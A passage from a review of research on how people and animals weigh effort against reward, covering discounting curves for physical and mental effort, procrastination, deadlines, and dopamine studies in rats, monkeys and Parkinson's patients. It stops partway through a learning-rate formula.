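The second experiment measured the exponent on force directly. People chose between two identical reaches in quick succession and a single reach against a greater force. For two reaches against 9 newtons each, the equally effortful single reach would be against 18 newtons if effort is proportional to force, and 12.7 newtons (9 times the square root of 2) if effort is proportional to force squared. For two participants whose results the researchers show in detail, the matching forces were 12 and 14 newtons. Across all participants, the average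 exponent was 2, with a 95% interval from 1.56 to 2.48.

This is useful support for the parabola that fits grip choices, because it comes from moderate forces, a different movement and no money. But it assumes that two reaches are twice as effortful as one. If the second reach felt only 80% as effortful as the first, the same choices would imply an exponent of about 1.7.

Participants also preferred reaching inwards, towards the middle of the body, to reaching outwards. An inward reach felt as effortful as an outward one when it had about 1 to 1.5 newtons more resistance, probably because people use larger muscles to reach inwards. The same force on the handle can therefore take different amounts of effort, which is a reason to look for a unit of effort based on what happens inside the body.

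### Energy as the unit

The obvious candidate for a common measure of physical effort is metabolic energy, the energy the body burns to make a movement. It can be measured in joules for any movement, so in principle it could be used to compare a grip, a climb and a reach.

In *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort*, 20 people repeatedly reached 20 cm out and back against five levels of resistance. The researchers measured their energy use from their breathing as they reached, then subtracted what they used when sitting still. In a later session, participants chose between five minutes of reaching with no resistance and a gamble. The gamble gave them a 53% to 95% chance of having to do five minutes of harder reaching, and otherwise they would sit quietly for five minutes. They made 150 of these choices and then carried out three, drawn at random.

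The researchers modelled the cost of reaching as x^α, where x is the energy in joules. If α is 1, an extra joule adds the same cost whether the reaching is easy or hard. If α is above 1, each extra joule adds more cost than the one before. The average α was 1.04, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.21, so the cost people assigned to reaching was, on average, about proportional to the energy. Individuals differed a lot. For 13 of the 20, a curve described the choices better than a straight line. Eight of these overvalued effort (α above 1) and five undervalued it (α below 1). The researchers treat this as a roughly equal split, which is reasonable with so few people.

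An exponent of 1 for energy does not necessarily contradict an exponent of 2 for force, because energy use may itself rise with the square of force. Energy use rose slightly faster than resistance, and a constant plus a squared term fitted it a little better than a straight line did (97% of the variance against 95%). But that difference is small, and five resistance levels are too few to show which fit is right. The researchers also point out that their reaches were easy. Close to a person's limit, pain, discomfort and the risk of injury might raise the cost of effort without using much more energy.

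Two results count against energy as the full explanation. First, the group's average energy use predicted a person's choices better than that person's own energy use did. Noise in the individual measurements could explain this, but the result fits poorly with the idea that people weigh the energy they personally burn. Second, distance was found not to matter. *Perceived effort for motor control and decision-making* (Cos, 2017) notes that ordinary reaching uses more energy over longer distances, so people who minimise energy should prefer the shorter of two reaches that take the same time. The energy study could not test this because every reach covered the same distance in about the same time. Energy therefore seems to track effort well when only the resistance changes, but less well when other features of the movement change too.

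### Time and accuracy

When people are free to move at their own speed, they don't choose the speed that uses the least energy. Bruening, Courter and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the effects of metabolic cost and accuracy on movement speed*, measured the energy that eight people used to reach 10 cm at a range of speeds, with up to 9 kg added at the hand. The total includes the energy the body uses at rest, about 73 joules a second. Very fast reaches use a lot of energy because moving fast is hard work, and very slow ones do because the resting use continues for longer. With no added weight, the reach that used the least energy took 0.66 seconds.

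In a second experiment, participants who chose their own speed took 0.78 seconds to reach. With 3.6 kg added, they took 0.90 seconds, while the reach that used the least energy took 0.76. The weight slowed people by 16%, close to the 14% predicted from energy use alone, but their reaches were always slower than the most energy-efficient ones.

Bruening and colleagues explain the gap by adding accuracy and time. In their model, people choose the speed that maximises

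(A × P − energy) / time

where A is the value of hitting the target, in joules, and P is the probability of hitting it at that speed. Slower reaches hit more often but take longer. The researchers fitted A, the only free number, to the four average durations (one for each weight), and the model matched all four to within 0.005 seconds. They then made the target smaller and kept the same A. The predictions were 0.01 to 0.04 seconds too slow, which is still good. A version with no penalty for time missed by about 0.2 seconds. The weakness is that nobody measured A independently, and the targets paid nothing.

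The time a movement takes can matter even when the energy it uses barely changes. In *Dissociating the Impact of Movement Time and Energy Costs on Decision-Making* (Saleri Lunazzi, Reynaud and Thura, 2021), 31 people watched 15 tokens jump one by one into a left or right circle, guessed which circle would end up with more, and reached to a target to report their guess. In one condition, the reach covered twice the usual distance in about twice the time, which the researchers estimated took little extra effort. In another, it covered twice the distance in the usual time.

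When reaches took longer, people guessed about 70 milliseconds sooner on average, perhaps to make up for some of the lost time. Of the 31 participants, 14 reliably guessed sooner and five guessed later. When reaches took more energy, the average guess time did not change. Ten people guessed sooner, eight guessed later and 13 stayed the same.

This is only indirect evidence about effort costs, because both targets always needed the same reach and participants could not avoid the work. The slow reaches were also harder to get right. Participants broke the timing rules on 48% of slow trials, compared with 22% of high-energy trials.

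### Mental effort

Physical effort can be measured in newtons or joules, but mental effort has no agreed unit, so experimenters increase a task's difficulty in numbered steps. *Computational modelling reveals distinct patterns of cognitive and physical motivation* compared the two kinds of effort in 20 elite rowers from Oxford University, who trained for about 21 hours a week, and 20 students with no history of competitive sport.

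In the mental task, participants watched several streams of letters and looked for a 7 in one of them. Whenever a 3 appeared in the middle, they had to switch their attention to a stream on the other side. The hardest level required six switches in 14 seconds. The physical task was a 14-second grip at 8% to 33% of maximum voluntary contraction. In each task, participants chose between the lowest level for one credit and a harder level for two to ten credits.

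The rowers were more willing to grip. A parabola described physical effort best in both groups, and the average k was 4.8 for the rowers and 7.7 for the non-athletes. For mental effort, the two groups accepted harder offers about equally often, but a hyperbola fit the non-athletes' choices best and a parabola fit the rowers' best, so the rowers seemed to tolerate easy mental work better.

So the same person can discount mental and physical effort along different curves, at least among non-athletes. The 2017 study by Chong and colleagues had already found that pattern with the same tasks. The difference between rowers and non-athletes is less certain, because each group had 20 people and the two curves again differ both in shape and in whether effort scales the reward. Participants' ratings of how mentally demanding each level was lend the difference some support. The rowers' ratings rose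 faster and faster, while the non-athletes' rose in a straight line.

Even if the difference is real, its cause is unclear. Training might teach people to tolerate moderate effort of any kind, or people who already tolerate it might be more likely to become rowers. The researchers suggest testing people before and after a training programme.

In *Cognitive effort for self, strangers, and charities*, Depow, Lin and Inzlicht (2022) found that a linear curve (in its scaling form) fitted better than parabolic or hyperbolic ones in both of their studies. Participants saw three digits and added a number to each, so that adding 3 to 2, 6 and 7 gives 590. The easy option was to remember the three digits for one credit, and the harder one paid between two and 12 credits. Counting the power function that Białaszek and colleagues preferred for sums, four different curves have now fitted mental effort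 best.

The lack of a unit probably explains much of the disagreement. Depow and colleagues planned to treat adding 9 as the hardest level, but participants rated adding 7 harder (6.3 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale), presumably because they could add 9 by adding 10 and subtracting 1. The researchers swapped the two levels before fitting their curves. The task also doesn't fix how far apart the levels are in difficulty, so the line may be straight only when plotted against the level number. Depow and colleagues accept that a wider range of difficulty might have given a parabola.

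Mental effort, unlike physical effort, does not yet have a standard discounting curve, and a curve fitted to one mental task poorly predicts discounting in another.

### Effort for other people

Depow and colleagues mainly tested whether people would do mental work for someone else. In the first study, participants earned money for themselves on some trials and for a charity of their choice on others. In the second study, they could also earn money for another student they did not know. Participants chose the harder option most often for themselves, less often for the charity and least often for the stranger. The fitted k was lowest for participants' own rewards and highest for the stranger's. Choice consistency (β) was lower when the money went to someone else.

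Other researchers have found the same reluctance for physical effort that benefits a stranger. The evidence on charities is less clear, because one experiment that compared separate groups found people willing to exert more physical effort for a charity than for themselves.

Depow and colleagues excluded anyone who chose the harder option on at least 85% of trials, which removed 71 of 123 recruits in the first study and 40 of 94 in the second. The people who remained probably minded the work more than most. The overall pattern was the same with everyone included, so the exclusions don't seem to explain the gap between self and others.

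People may show a higher k when working for a stranger because they care less about the stranger's money, which is a simpler explanation than the same work feeling harder. If effort subtracts a fixed amount and a person values each credit for the stranger at half of a credit for herself, an offer is worth 0.5M − kE, which is half of M − 2kE. A researcher who assumes that she values all credits equally will estimate a k twice as high and a β half as high. Depow and colleagues found both a higher k and a lower β for others. Their model scales the reward instead of subtracting from it, so the match is not exact, but the effort may be no more aversive when it is for a stranger.

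They also tried to explain why some people worked more for others. For each participant, they trained a classifier to predict whether a trial was for the participant or for someone else, using decision time, accuracy, response time, effort and reward. The worse the classifier did, the more that participant worked for others, which the researchers take to mean that helpful people think of others as more like themselves. However, accuracy and response time depend partly on whether the participant chose the easy task. If someone picks the easy task mostly when working for strangers, their trials will be easy to classify for that reason alone, so the correlation is weak evidence of how people think of others.

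### Effort that is due later

Most laboratory tasks require effort within seconds, but people often agree to do next month what they would refuse to do today. Le Bouc and Pessiglione (2022), in *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, measured how delay changes the weight people give to effort. Participants first put a price on various tasks, for example by saying how many sit-ups would be fair for €5. They then chose between a smaller effort sooner and a larger one later, and likewise between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. All offers were hypothetical.

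On average, delay reduced the cost of effort faster than it reduced the value of rewards. The two rates were only weakly correlated across people (0.29), so someone who is patient about rewards may still be keen to put off work. In Le Bouc and Pessiglione's model, a task that is D days away has a subjective value of

SV = M / (1 + aD) − C / (1 + bD)

where C is the cost of the effort in euros, and a and b are the rates at which delay shrinks the reward and the cost. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a task pays €10 and its effort costs €6, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.2. Doing it today is worth €4. Doing it tomorrow is worth 10/1.05 − 6/1.2, or €4.52, so the person puts it off. Tomorrow the same comparison comes round again and she puts it off again. If b were also 0.05, tomorrow would be worth €3.81 and she would do the task today.

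The researchers tested the model on two kinds of procrastination. In the laboratory, 43 participants chose whether to do tasks and get the reward immediately or to do both the next day. They believed they would come back, but the experimenters cancelled the second visit. At home, they had 30 days to complete ten administrative forms, and they received no payment for any part of the study until they did. Six of them never sent the forms.

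People whose effort costs shrank faster with delay postponed more in both settings, while how fast they discounted rewards did not predict postponement in either. Using rates taken from the earlier choices, the model predicted only 57% of the laboratory decisions, where guessing would give 50%. For the forms, its predicted delays correlated only modestly with the actual ones (0.29). A version of the model in which people decide afresh each day fitted better than one in which they pick a date at the start and stick to it.

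The evidence that delayed effort weighs less is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how the researchers described the delay. In a pilot with eight people, the delay was the exact date of the effort. It had no consistent effect, and if anything people wanted to get the effort over with. For the main experiment, the researchers reworded the delay as a time limit, and people then preferred later efforts. But a later time limit is never worse than an earlier one, since a person can always do the work early, so some of the preference could be for flexibility. The link with procrastination at home suggests that the measure captures something real, but a fair test would use fixed dates and many more than eight people.

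### Deadlines and goals

A deadline can also make people choose more effort. In *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline*, participants had eight trials to reach a goal, and squeezing harder moved them further towards it. On each trial they chose between a light grip with more coins and a hard grip with fewer. If they missed the goal, they lost all the coins from that block. Because the hard grip earned fewer coins, unlike in a standard effort task, any preference for it had to come from the progress it made towards the goal.

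The researchers define deadline pressure as the work remaining divided by the trials remaining, and it predicted choices better than the two quantities entered separately. In the best-fitting model, an option's value is its coins plus a term that multiplies its effort by the pressure and by the person's sensitivity to pressure:

SV = M + s × pressure × E

In an invented example, s is 20 and a person chooses between five coins for an effort of 0.3 and three coins for an effort of 0.6. With two units of work left and four trials to go, the pressure is 0.5. The light grip is worth 5 + 3 = 8 and the hard one 3 + 6 = 9, so the person squeezes hard. With only 0.8 units left and the same four trials, the pressure is 0.2 and the values are 6.2 and 5.4, so the person chooses the light grip. After reaching the goal, participants went back to avoiding effort.

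The 30 people in the brain-scanning study had also done a standard effort task without a goal. The usual parabolic model gave a positive k for all of them in that task, but a k of zero for all but one in the task with deadlines. A k of zero would mean that effort didn't lower the value of rewards for them, which can't be right, since they avoided effort both before the deadline task and after reaching each goal.

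A better reading is that effort still counted against an option, but the progress it produced was worth more. The design can't separate the effect of effort from that of progress, because harder grips generally made more progress. In a further online experiment with no physical effort, participants still gave up rewards for progress, and pressure affected their choices in a similar way. This suggests that people were after the progress and not the effort itself. An observer who did not know about the goal would badly misjudge how much these participants mind effort.

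### Before and after the work

People sometimes value a thing more because they worked for it. For example, they prefer furniture they assembled themselves and are reluctant to abandon a project that has already taken a lot of work. In *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value* (2025), Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman tested whether effort switches from lowering an outcome's value to raising it once the effort is in the past.

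In one study, 91 people chose between money and a mug worth 15 Polish złoty, about $4. The mug required climbing 45, 75, 115, 175 or 270 stairs. Some participants, in the future-effort condition, read that they could get the mug by climbing the stairs. The others read that they already owned the mug because they had climbed the stairs, and chose whether to keep it or swap it for money. Everyone first answered about an imaginary mug and imaginary stairs. Two to three weeks later, some repeated the imaginary version and others did a "real" one, in which they climbed 270 steps on a stair machine before making any choices, saw the actual mug and received the outcome of one choice.

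More stairs made people less likely to choose the mug when the effort lay ahead, in both the real and imaginary versions. When the effort was in the past, more stairs made them slightly more likely to keep the mug in the real version (slope 0.10, 95% interval 0.01 to 0.19) and slightly less likely in the imaginary one.

To describe these patterns, Marcowski and colleagues wrote a formula with two parts, which they call the dual-system power model:

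SV = M × [1 + w × d₁ × E^g₁ − (1 − w) × d₂ × E^g₂]

The first part adds value as effort rises and the second removes it. Each is a power function with its own size (d) and exponent (g), and the weight w, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. When w is close to 0, the formula is an ordinary discount curve. When it is close to 1, effort only adds value. In between, the curve can change direction. In one of the researchers' examples, with w = 0.5, d₁ = 4, g₁ = 1.5, d₂ = 3 and g₂ = 3, a reward of 10 is worth 15.2 at half of full effort, peaks at about 16.7 at three-quarters and falls to 15 at full effort.

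The researchers fitted this formula to each person's choices and sorted the resulting curves by shape.

| As effort rises, the mug's value | Effort in the future | Effort in the past |
|---|---|---|
| falls throughout | 41% | 25% |
| rises throughout | 8% | 16% |
| changes direction | 51% | 59% |

Falling curves were more common for future effort and rising ones for past effort, as the researchers predicted. The fitted w was also higher for past effort. Surprisingly, over half the curves in each column change direction. That share is probably too high, because the formula has five free parameters and each person faced only five effort levels, so slightly inconsistent choices can easily bend the fitted curve.

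The formula correctly predicted 73% of choices about future effort and 71% of choices about past effort that the researchers had left out of the fitting, compared with 67% and 63% for a single power function. Extra parameters alone should not improve predictions of left-out choices, so some people's valuations probably depart from a simple falling curve. But the formula was the best of the eight models in only about a third of cases, and most of the others were discount curves, which can only fall. Comparing it with a single curve that could either rise or fall would have been a harder test.

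The study's most serious limit is that the choices were not tied to the effort participants performed. In the real version, everyone climbed the same 270 steps before learning that the climb had anything to do with a mug. Some then read that they had earned the mug by climbing 45 stairs, which they had not done, while others read that they had earned it by climbing 270, which they had climbed for no stated reason. The result shows how people respond to a description of past effort soon after real exercise. A better test would have people climb different numbers of stairs to earn the mug and then offer to buy it back from them.

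## What dopamine does when effort is weighed against reward

Dopamine is a chemical that neurons release to influence other neurons. Cells in the midbrain supply it to the striatum, a large structure deep in the forebrain, including the nucleus accumbens at its lower end. Rats with too little dopamine in the accumbens stop working for food they would normally work for, which suggests that dopamine tracks something like subjective value, rising with the reward and falling with the effort. In recordings, however, dopamine rises reliably with the size of a coming reward but hardly falls with the effort needed to get it, and researchers disagree about what this means for its role in effort decisions.

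### Less dopamine moves rats to the easier food

Experimenters have weakened dopamine signalling in rats by destroying dopamine fibres in the accumbens with a toxin, by blocking either of the two main families of dopamine receptor, D1 and D2, and by giving tetrabenazine, a drug that stops neurons from storing dopamine for release. In the lever-pressing task, where rats can press for pellets they like or eat free chow, Salamone and colleagues report that all of these treatments make rats press less and eat much more chow. In the T-maze, depletion and receptor blockade make rats climb the barrier less often, although the rats still distinguish large rewards from small ones and still want food.

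*The Novel Atypical Dopamine Uptake Inhibitor (S)-CE-123 Partially Reverses the Effort-Related Effects* describes a typical experiment. Each of eight rats did the task after a dummy treatment, after 1 milligram of tetrabenazine per kilogram of body weight, and after the same dose combined with 6, 12 or 24 milligrams per kilogram of CE-123, a drug that slows the removal of dopamine from the space between neurons. Tetrabenazine lowered pressing by about ten standard errors and raised chow eating by about eight. A difference of two standard errors is usually enough to rule out chance. The highest dose of CE-123 partly reversed both effects, by nearly four standard errors for pressing and nearly eight for chow.

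Tetrabenazine depletes serotonin and noradrenaline as well as dopamine. Periche-Tomas and colleagues report that several drugs that raise dopamine restore normal choices after tetrabenazine, while drugs that raise only serotonin or noradrenaline do not. Tetrabenazine's effect on choices therefore seems to depend on dopamine.

Tetrabenazine seems to make rats work less for food without reducing their appetite. In *The VMAT-2 Inhibitor Tetrabenazine Affects Effort-Related Decision Making* (Randall, Lee and colleagues, 2014), rats on the drug worked for less time and gave up earlier as the number of presses per pellet rose, but they ate as much chow as before, whereas rats fed beforehand eat less chow. In *Comparison of acute treatment with delayed-onset versus rapid-acting antidepressants*, tetrabenazine lowered pressing and raised chow eating, but haloperidol, which blocks D2 receptors, lowered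 pressing without changing chow eating. A fall in pressing alone is harder to interpret, since a sluggish rat would also press less.

In *Effort, timing and choice*, Almeida-Correa, Wesemann and colleagues (2026) measured both dopamine and behaviour in rats and mice given tetrabenazine. Using probes that sample the fluid around neurons, they found that 1.5 milligrams per kilogram lowered dopamine in the accumbens and upper striatum of rats for a sustained period. Mice started with more dopamine, and even doses several times higher left much of it in the accumbens, with large differences between animals. This is useful causal evidence, because the drug changed behaviour in rats, where it removed most of the dopamine, but had little or no effect on the mice's willingness to work.

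Drugs that raise dopamine increase pressing in some versions of the task but not others. In the standard task, GBR-12909, which like CE-123 slows the removal of dopamine, had no effect on pressing, and amphetamine reduced it. Almeida-Correa and colleagues then increased the requirement from five presses to eight, added a 30-second wait between trials and switched on a light when a reward was available. With these changes, both drugs increased pressing. But the rats on GBR-12909 also started pressing sooner after each wait and so fitted more trials into the session, so some of the increase probably came from better timing rather than a greater tolerance of work.

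The same drug also reduced chow eating in rats that had learned that pressing no longer produced pellets, but it did not make them press again. In the 2020 comparison of antidepressants, amphetamine reduced chow eating without changing pressing. A drug that raises dopamine can therefore increase the ratio of pellets to chow by making chow less appealing, and experimenters who score only that ratio could mistake this for a greater willingness to work.

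Dopamine's role also depends on the type of effort. *What Is the Relationship between Dopamine and Effort?* (Walton and Bouret, 2019) reports that dopamine depletion in the accumbens makes rats less willing to climb barriers or press a lever repeatedly, but has little effect on their choices between options that require different amounts of force. Most human studies vary force, so the rat results may not apply to them directly.

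### Recordings follow the reward more than the effort

If dopamine represented subjective value, a cue for a hard option should trigger less dopamine release than a cue for an easy option with the same reward. Gan and colleagues tested this in rats with voltammetry, which uses a fine electrode to detect changes in dopamine within a fraction of a second. The reference option was 16 lever presses for one food pellet. The other options were four pellets or none for 16 presses, and one pellet for 2 or 32 presses.

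The experimenters chose the numbers of pellets and presses so that rats preferred four pellets to one about as strongly as they preferred 2 presses to 16. The cue for four pellets consistently triggered more dopamine release in the accumbens than the reference cue did. The cue for 2 presses triggered slightly more, but only in rats with fewer than ten sessions of experience. After that the difference disappeared, even though the rats still strongly preferred the easier option and responded faster to it. The cue for 32 presses did not reliably trigger less release than the reference cue.

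The experimenters swapped the meaning of the cues each day and analysed only the trials after a rat had settled on the better option, so the rats were not simply acting out of habit. But *A Neural Circuit Mechanism for the Involvements of Dopamine in Effort-Related Choices* points out that the dopamine measurements come from forced trials, in which the rat saw only one cue. Effort might influence dopamine more when the rat has two options to choose between.

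Hollon and colleagues, in an experiment that Walton and Bouret also describe, gave rats a choice between one pellet for 4 presses and four pellets for a larger number. The rats preferred the four pellets when these required 8 presses, but on average they switched to the single pellet when the requirement rose to 32 or more. The cue for four pellets still triggered more dopamine release, so predictions of the rats' choices based on dopamine would often have been wrong.

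Recordings from single neurons in monkeys show a similar pattern. Pasquereau and Turner found that 47% of dopamine neurons responded differently to cues for different rewards, but only 13% responded differently to cues for different efforts. One possible reason is that the monkeys did not much mind the effort, which changed their willingness to work in only a few sessions. Varazzani and colleagues therefore used a task in which reward and effort affected monkeys' willingness to work about equally, and the dopamine neurons were still much more sensitive to reward than to effort.

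Walton and Bouret are reviewing their own work here, since at least one of them took part in each of the studies by Gan, Hollon and Varazzani. But the findings agree across rats and monkeys, and across dopamine release and neuronal firing, so they are hard to attribute to a quirk of one method. They give good reason to reject the idea that the brief rise in dopamine after a cue represents an option's net value. Effort may still have some effect on dopamine, because several of the studies found a small reduction for harder options.

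### Does dopamine lower the cost or signal the benefit?

Two explanations of the depletion results remain. On the cost account, dopamine makes effort less of a deterrent or supplies the energy to overcome it, so a rat with little dopamine finds the same work harder to take on. On the benefit account, which Walton and Bouret favour, dopamine signals how good the coming reward is, which determines how much effort is worth making. A rat with little dopamine then works less because the reward motivates it less.

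These accounts are hard to separate because both predict the switch to chow. Subjective value can be written as SV = bM − kE, where b is the weight on reward (M) and k is the weight on effort (E). In an invented example, the pellets are worth 10, the chow is worth 4 and the effort of pressing subtracts 4.

| | Pellets, after pressing | Free chow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal dopamine | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 | pellets |
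| Low dopamine doubles the cost of effort | 10 − 8 = 2 | 4 | chow |
| Low dopamine halves the weight on reward | 5 − 4 = 1 | 2 | chow |

The usual control tests do not distinguish the cost account from the benefit account either. If both foods are free, the rat prefers the pellets in all three rows. If the pressing is so light that its effort cost is normally only 1, the rat also keeps pressing in all three. Researchers often take the finding that low dopamine spares food preferences and easy tasks as support for the cost account, but it fits the benefit account as well.

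Chow eating is more informative. If low dopamine halved the appeal of all food, rats should behave as if they had already eaten, and eat less chow. They eat as much or more, so a simple version of the benefit account fails. Walton and Bouret's version fits this result because it concerns how strongly a reward motivates action (whether, when and how fast an animal sets out to get it), not how much the animal enjoys food already in front of it.

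The recordings fit the benefit account more directly, since dopamine rises with the reward. They do not refute the cost account, because dopamine could be necessary for work without varying with the amount of work. They are stronger evidence against a version of the cost account in which the brain releases extra dopamine in proportion to the effort ahead, because dopamine, if anything, falls slightly as that effort increases.

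There is some evidence that expecting effort increases dopamine activity when there is no decision to make. *Distinct roles of anterior cingulate and subcortical regions supporting effort evaluation* reviews brain-scanning studies in which people knew the reward and the effort in advance but did not choose whether to take part. Expecting more effort raised activity in the midbrain region that contains most dopamine neurons, especially when the reward was larger. Scans measure blood flow, not dopamine, so this is suggestive at best. But effort might make an option less attractive while someone is deciding, then require more energy once the person has committed to it.

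Walton and Bouret speculate that dopamine reflects the rate of reward an animal can expect, so effort lowers it only when the work makes rewards come more slowly. In most laboratory tasks the work uses little energy and the experimenters keep the pace of trials constant, so effort would have little effect on dopamine. This would explain why some experiments find a larger effect of effort than others. Researchers could test the idea by having animals make the same lever presses in two conditions, only one of which reduces the number of later trials.

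At least one result is hard to reconcile with either account. Minnaard, Luijendijk and colleagues (2022), in *Increased elasticity of sucrose demand during hyperdopaminergic states in rats*, studied how the amount of sucrose that rats consumed changed with the effort required to get it. When dopamine activity was high, consumption became more sensitive to the required effort. On either account it should have become less sensitive, because rats should accept high effort more readily if dopamine makes effort less of a deterrent or the reward more attractive.

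### Dopamine after the work is done

Both accounts concern effort still to come. Tanaka, O'Doherty and Sakagami (2019), in *The cost of obtaining rewards enhances the reward prediction error signal*, also looked at what happens after the effort. They recorded 70 dopamine neurons in two monkeys. On hard trials, the monkeys had to hold their gaze on a small square for at least 1.6 seconds, which monkeys find difficult. On easy trials, they looked around freely and then had to hold their gaze for only a tenth of a second. A second cue then showed whether the monkey would get 0.3 millilitres of water or nothing.

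The monkeys failed more often on hard trials, so the experimenters cancelled some easy trials at random to equalise the chance of reward. As in the other recordings, the neurons responded slightly less to the cue for a hard trial. But once the monkeys had held their gaze, the neurons responded more strongly to the cue for water on hard trials than on easy ones. In a version where the second cue gave no information, they also responded more strongly to the water itself on hard trials.

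Dopamine neurons are known to signal reward prediction errors, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, which animals learn from. Tanaka and colleagues therefore predicted that the monkeys would learn faster after high-effort trials. They showed the monkeys pairs of new images, with one image in each pair leading to water. Both monkeys learned to pick the right image faster when they had just done the version that took more effort.

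The effect on the neurons was small. The researchers measured how well a neuron's responses separated the two kinds of trial, on a scale where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. The median was 0.53 for the water cue, 0.55 for the water, and 0.47 for the cost cue, where a value below 0.5 means a weaker response to the costly option. When given a choice, only one monkey clearly preferred the water cue that followed the costly trial. Keeping the eyes still is also an unusual kind of effort, closer to patience or concentration than to pressing a lever.

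A newer study in mice, *Cholinergic modulation of dopamine release drives effortful behavior* (Touponse, Pomrenze and colleagues, 2025), finds a similar effect with more ordinary work and traces it to the accumbens. Mice had to poke their noses into a hole an increasing number of times for the same amount of sucrose, while fluorescent sensors in the accumbens recorded dopamine and another chemical messenger, acetylcholine. When a reward followed more pokes, cells in the accumbens released more acetylcholine just before the dopamine surge. The acetylcholine acted on the ends of the dopamine fibres and increased the dopamine they released, but it made no difference after easy rewards. SFARI, which funded the study, describes the results in *Acetylcholine Helps Dopamine Reward Hard Work* (2026).

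The researchers conclude that the boost arises in the accumbens, so recordings from dopamine cells in the midbrain could miss it. This could explain part of the disagreement between studies of dopamine firing and studies of dopamine release. However, Tanaka and colleagues found a similar boost in midbrain firing, so the accumbens cannot be the only source in every species and task.

When the researchers disrupted acetylcholine signalling in the accumbens, the mice became less willing to work as the requirement rose, but they collected easy sucrose as before. The dopamine boost comes after the pokes, too late to affect the decision that led to them. It could still influence the next decision by strengthening what the mouse learns about rewards that take effort. If so, interfering with dopamine would reduce an animal's willingness to work partly by removing the boost that past work normally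 produces. Almeida-Correa and colleagues also attribute some of the conflict in the literature to comparing dopamine measured before the effort with dopamine measured after it.

Dopamine also changes more slowly. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* recorded dopamine in two monkeys and related it to their success rate over many trials. The task did not vary effort, so the study cannot settle the argument. It is still relevant because a drug or a toxin changes dopamine for hours, while most of the recordings that researchers compare with the drug studies cover a few seconds after a cue.

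### Parkinson's disease, on and off medication

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and many patients take drugs that replace dopamine or imitate it, so researchers can compare the same people with more and less dopamine signalling. *Dopamine enhances willingness to exert effort for reward in Parkinson's disease* (Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues, 2015) tested 26 patients on an apple-gathering task, once on their usual medication and once after stopping it overnight, about a week apart. None of the patients had clinical apathy or depression. Another 26 people without the disease, of similar age, also did the task twice.

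Each offer combined one of six stakes, from 1 to 15 imaginary apples, with one of six grip forces, from 60% to 110% of maximum voluntary contraction. For each stake, the researchers estimated the force at a person's indifference point. The average was about 93% of maximum on medication and 89% off it (4.34 and 3.89 on the six-level force scale).

The medication did not reliably increase the patients' maximum force, which was 360 newtons on medication and 354 newtons off it. Patients whose movement improved more did not reliably change their choices more. Medicated patients also did not fail more often on the grips they accepted, as they might have if the drugs had just made them reckless.

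Patients were less willing than the healthy group to work for a single apple, whether or not they had taken their medication. For the three largest stakes, medicated patients were more willing than the healthy group. The tops of the curves need some caution because many of the highest forces were near or above what people had managed in calibration, and refusing an offer saved time.

This experiment shows that dopamine drugs make patients accept more effort for reward, but it can't show whether the drugs reduce the weight on effort or increase the weight on reward. A patient is indifferent when bM = kE, where b is the weight on reward M and k is the weight on effort E. The most effort the patient will accept is therefore bM/k, which doubles whether b doubles or k halves. If choice consistency stays the same, the two effects can be distinguished by how sharply acceptance changes with reward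 and with effort.

Two closer studies suggest that the effect is mainly on benefit. Herz and Brown (2023), in *Moving, fast and slow*, report that in the 2018 study by Le Heron and colleagues, medication mainly raised acceptance of offers with both high reward and high effort. They also describe a 2016 study by Le Bouc and colleagues, in which patients squeezed a grip to earn money and chose between easier and harder grips. In the model that fitted best, medication increased the weight patients gave to reward and, separately, the speed at which they built up force. Lower weight on reward was associated with apathy, and slower build-up of force with slowness of movement.

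Patients' slowness was once promising evidence for the cost account. Mazzoni and colleagues found that seven medicated patients could reach as fast as a task required but needed more attempts than healthy people to produce enough fast reaches. They concluded that the patients were more reluctant to spend energy. Herz and Brown object that very slow movements use more energy, not less, and that patients are also slow to relax a grip, which wastes energy. They argue that patients have trouble switching between holding still and moving, which could still count as an effort cost, but not one that researchers can measure as energy.

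### Drugs in healthy people

In an experiment reported by Periche-Tomas and colleagues, methylphenidate, a stimulant that raises dopamine and noradrenaline, and sulpiride, which blocks D2 receptors, both made healthy people more willing to choose demanding mental work. The effect was strongest in people whose striatum made less dopamine before taking the drugs. Sulpiride probably raises dopamine too, because some of the D2 receptors it blocks sit on the dopamine neurons themselves and hold back release. In the fitted models, dopamine increased the weight given to the benefits of the work relative to its costs.

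Other results on mental effort are less consistent. In one comparison, lowering dopamine made rats less willing to do physical work but not mental work. Periche-Tomas and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the tasks and brain regions involved, since mental effort may rely more on dopamine in the frontal cortex. In Parkinson's disease, medication made patients less inclined to avoid demanding mental tasks even when no reward was at stake. This is hard for the benefit account to explain, since without a reward dopamine has little benefit to amplify, although patients may have valued doing well for its own sake.

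Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, report that dopamine in the striatum can also reduce sensitivity to an implicit cost of effort. For mental work, the evidence seems to suggest that dopamine has some of both effects, increasing the weight on reward and reducing the weight on effort.

*Changing the motivation for mental work with temporal interference stimulation* describes an experiment that targeted the striatum with electric currents that combine to stimulate tissue deep in the brain. Stimulation made people more sensitive to both reward and mental effort, but left their overall willingness to work unchanged. Scans showed that striatal activity fell as effort rose, which it did not do under a sham treatment. So activity in the striatum can reflect effort, even if dopamine release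 mostly doesn't. But an equal rise in the weights people give to reward and effort looks the same in their choices as a rise in consistency, so the stimulation may have made people more careful in general.

In *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning*, Jarvis, Obawede and colleagues (2026) gave 800 milligrams of sulpiride to 23 healthy adults and a placebo to 19. At this dose, the drug blocks D2 receptors on the cells that receive dopamine. Participants then made 300 choices between two images, each of which paid off with either a 70% or 30% probability. The probabilities changed every 12 or 24 trials without warning. Participants had to squeeze with at least 5% of their maximum force to choose one image and at least 44% to choose the other.

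In the researchers' model, people update the value V that they expect from an image after each outcome r, which is 1 for a reward and 0 for none:

new V = V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α says how far the expectation moves towards the latest outcome. The researchers let it depend on how hard the person had just squeezed (E, as a share of maximum force):

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−G)), where G = γ + φE after a reward and G = γ − φE after no reward

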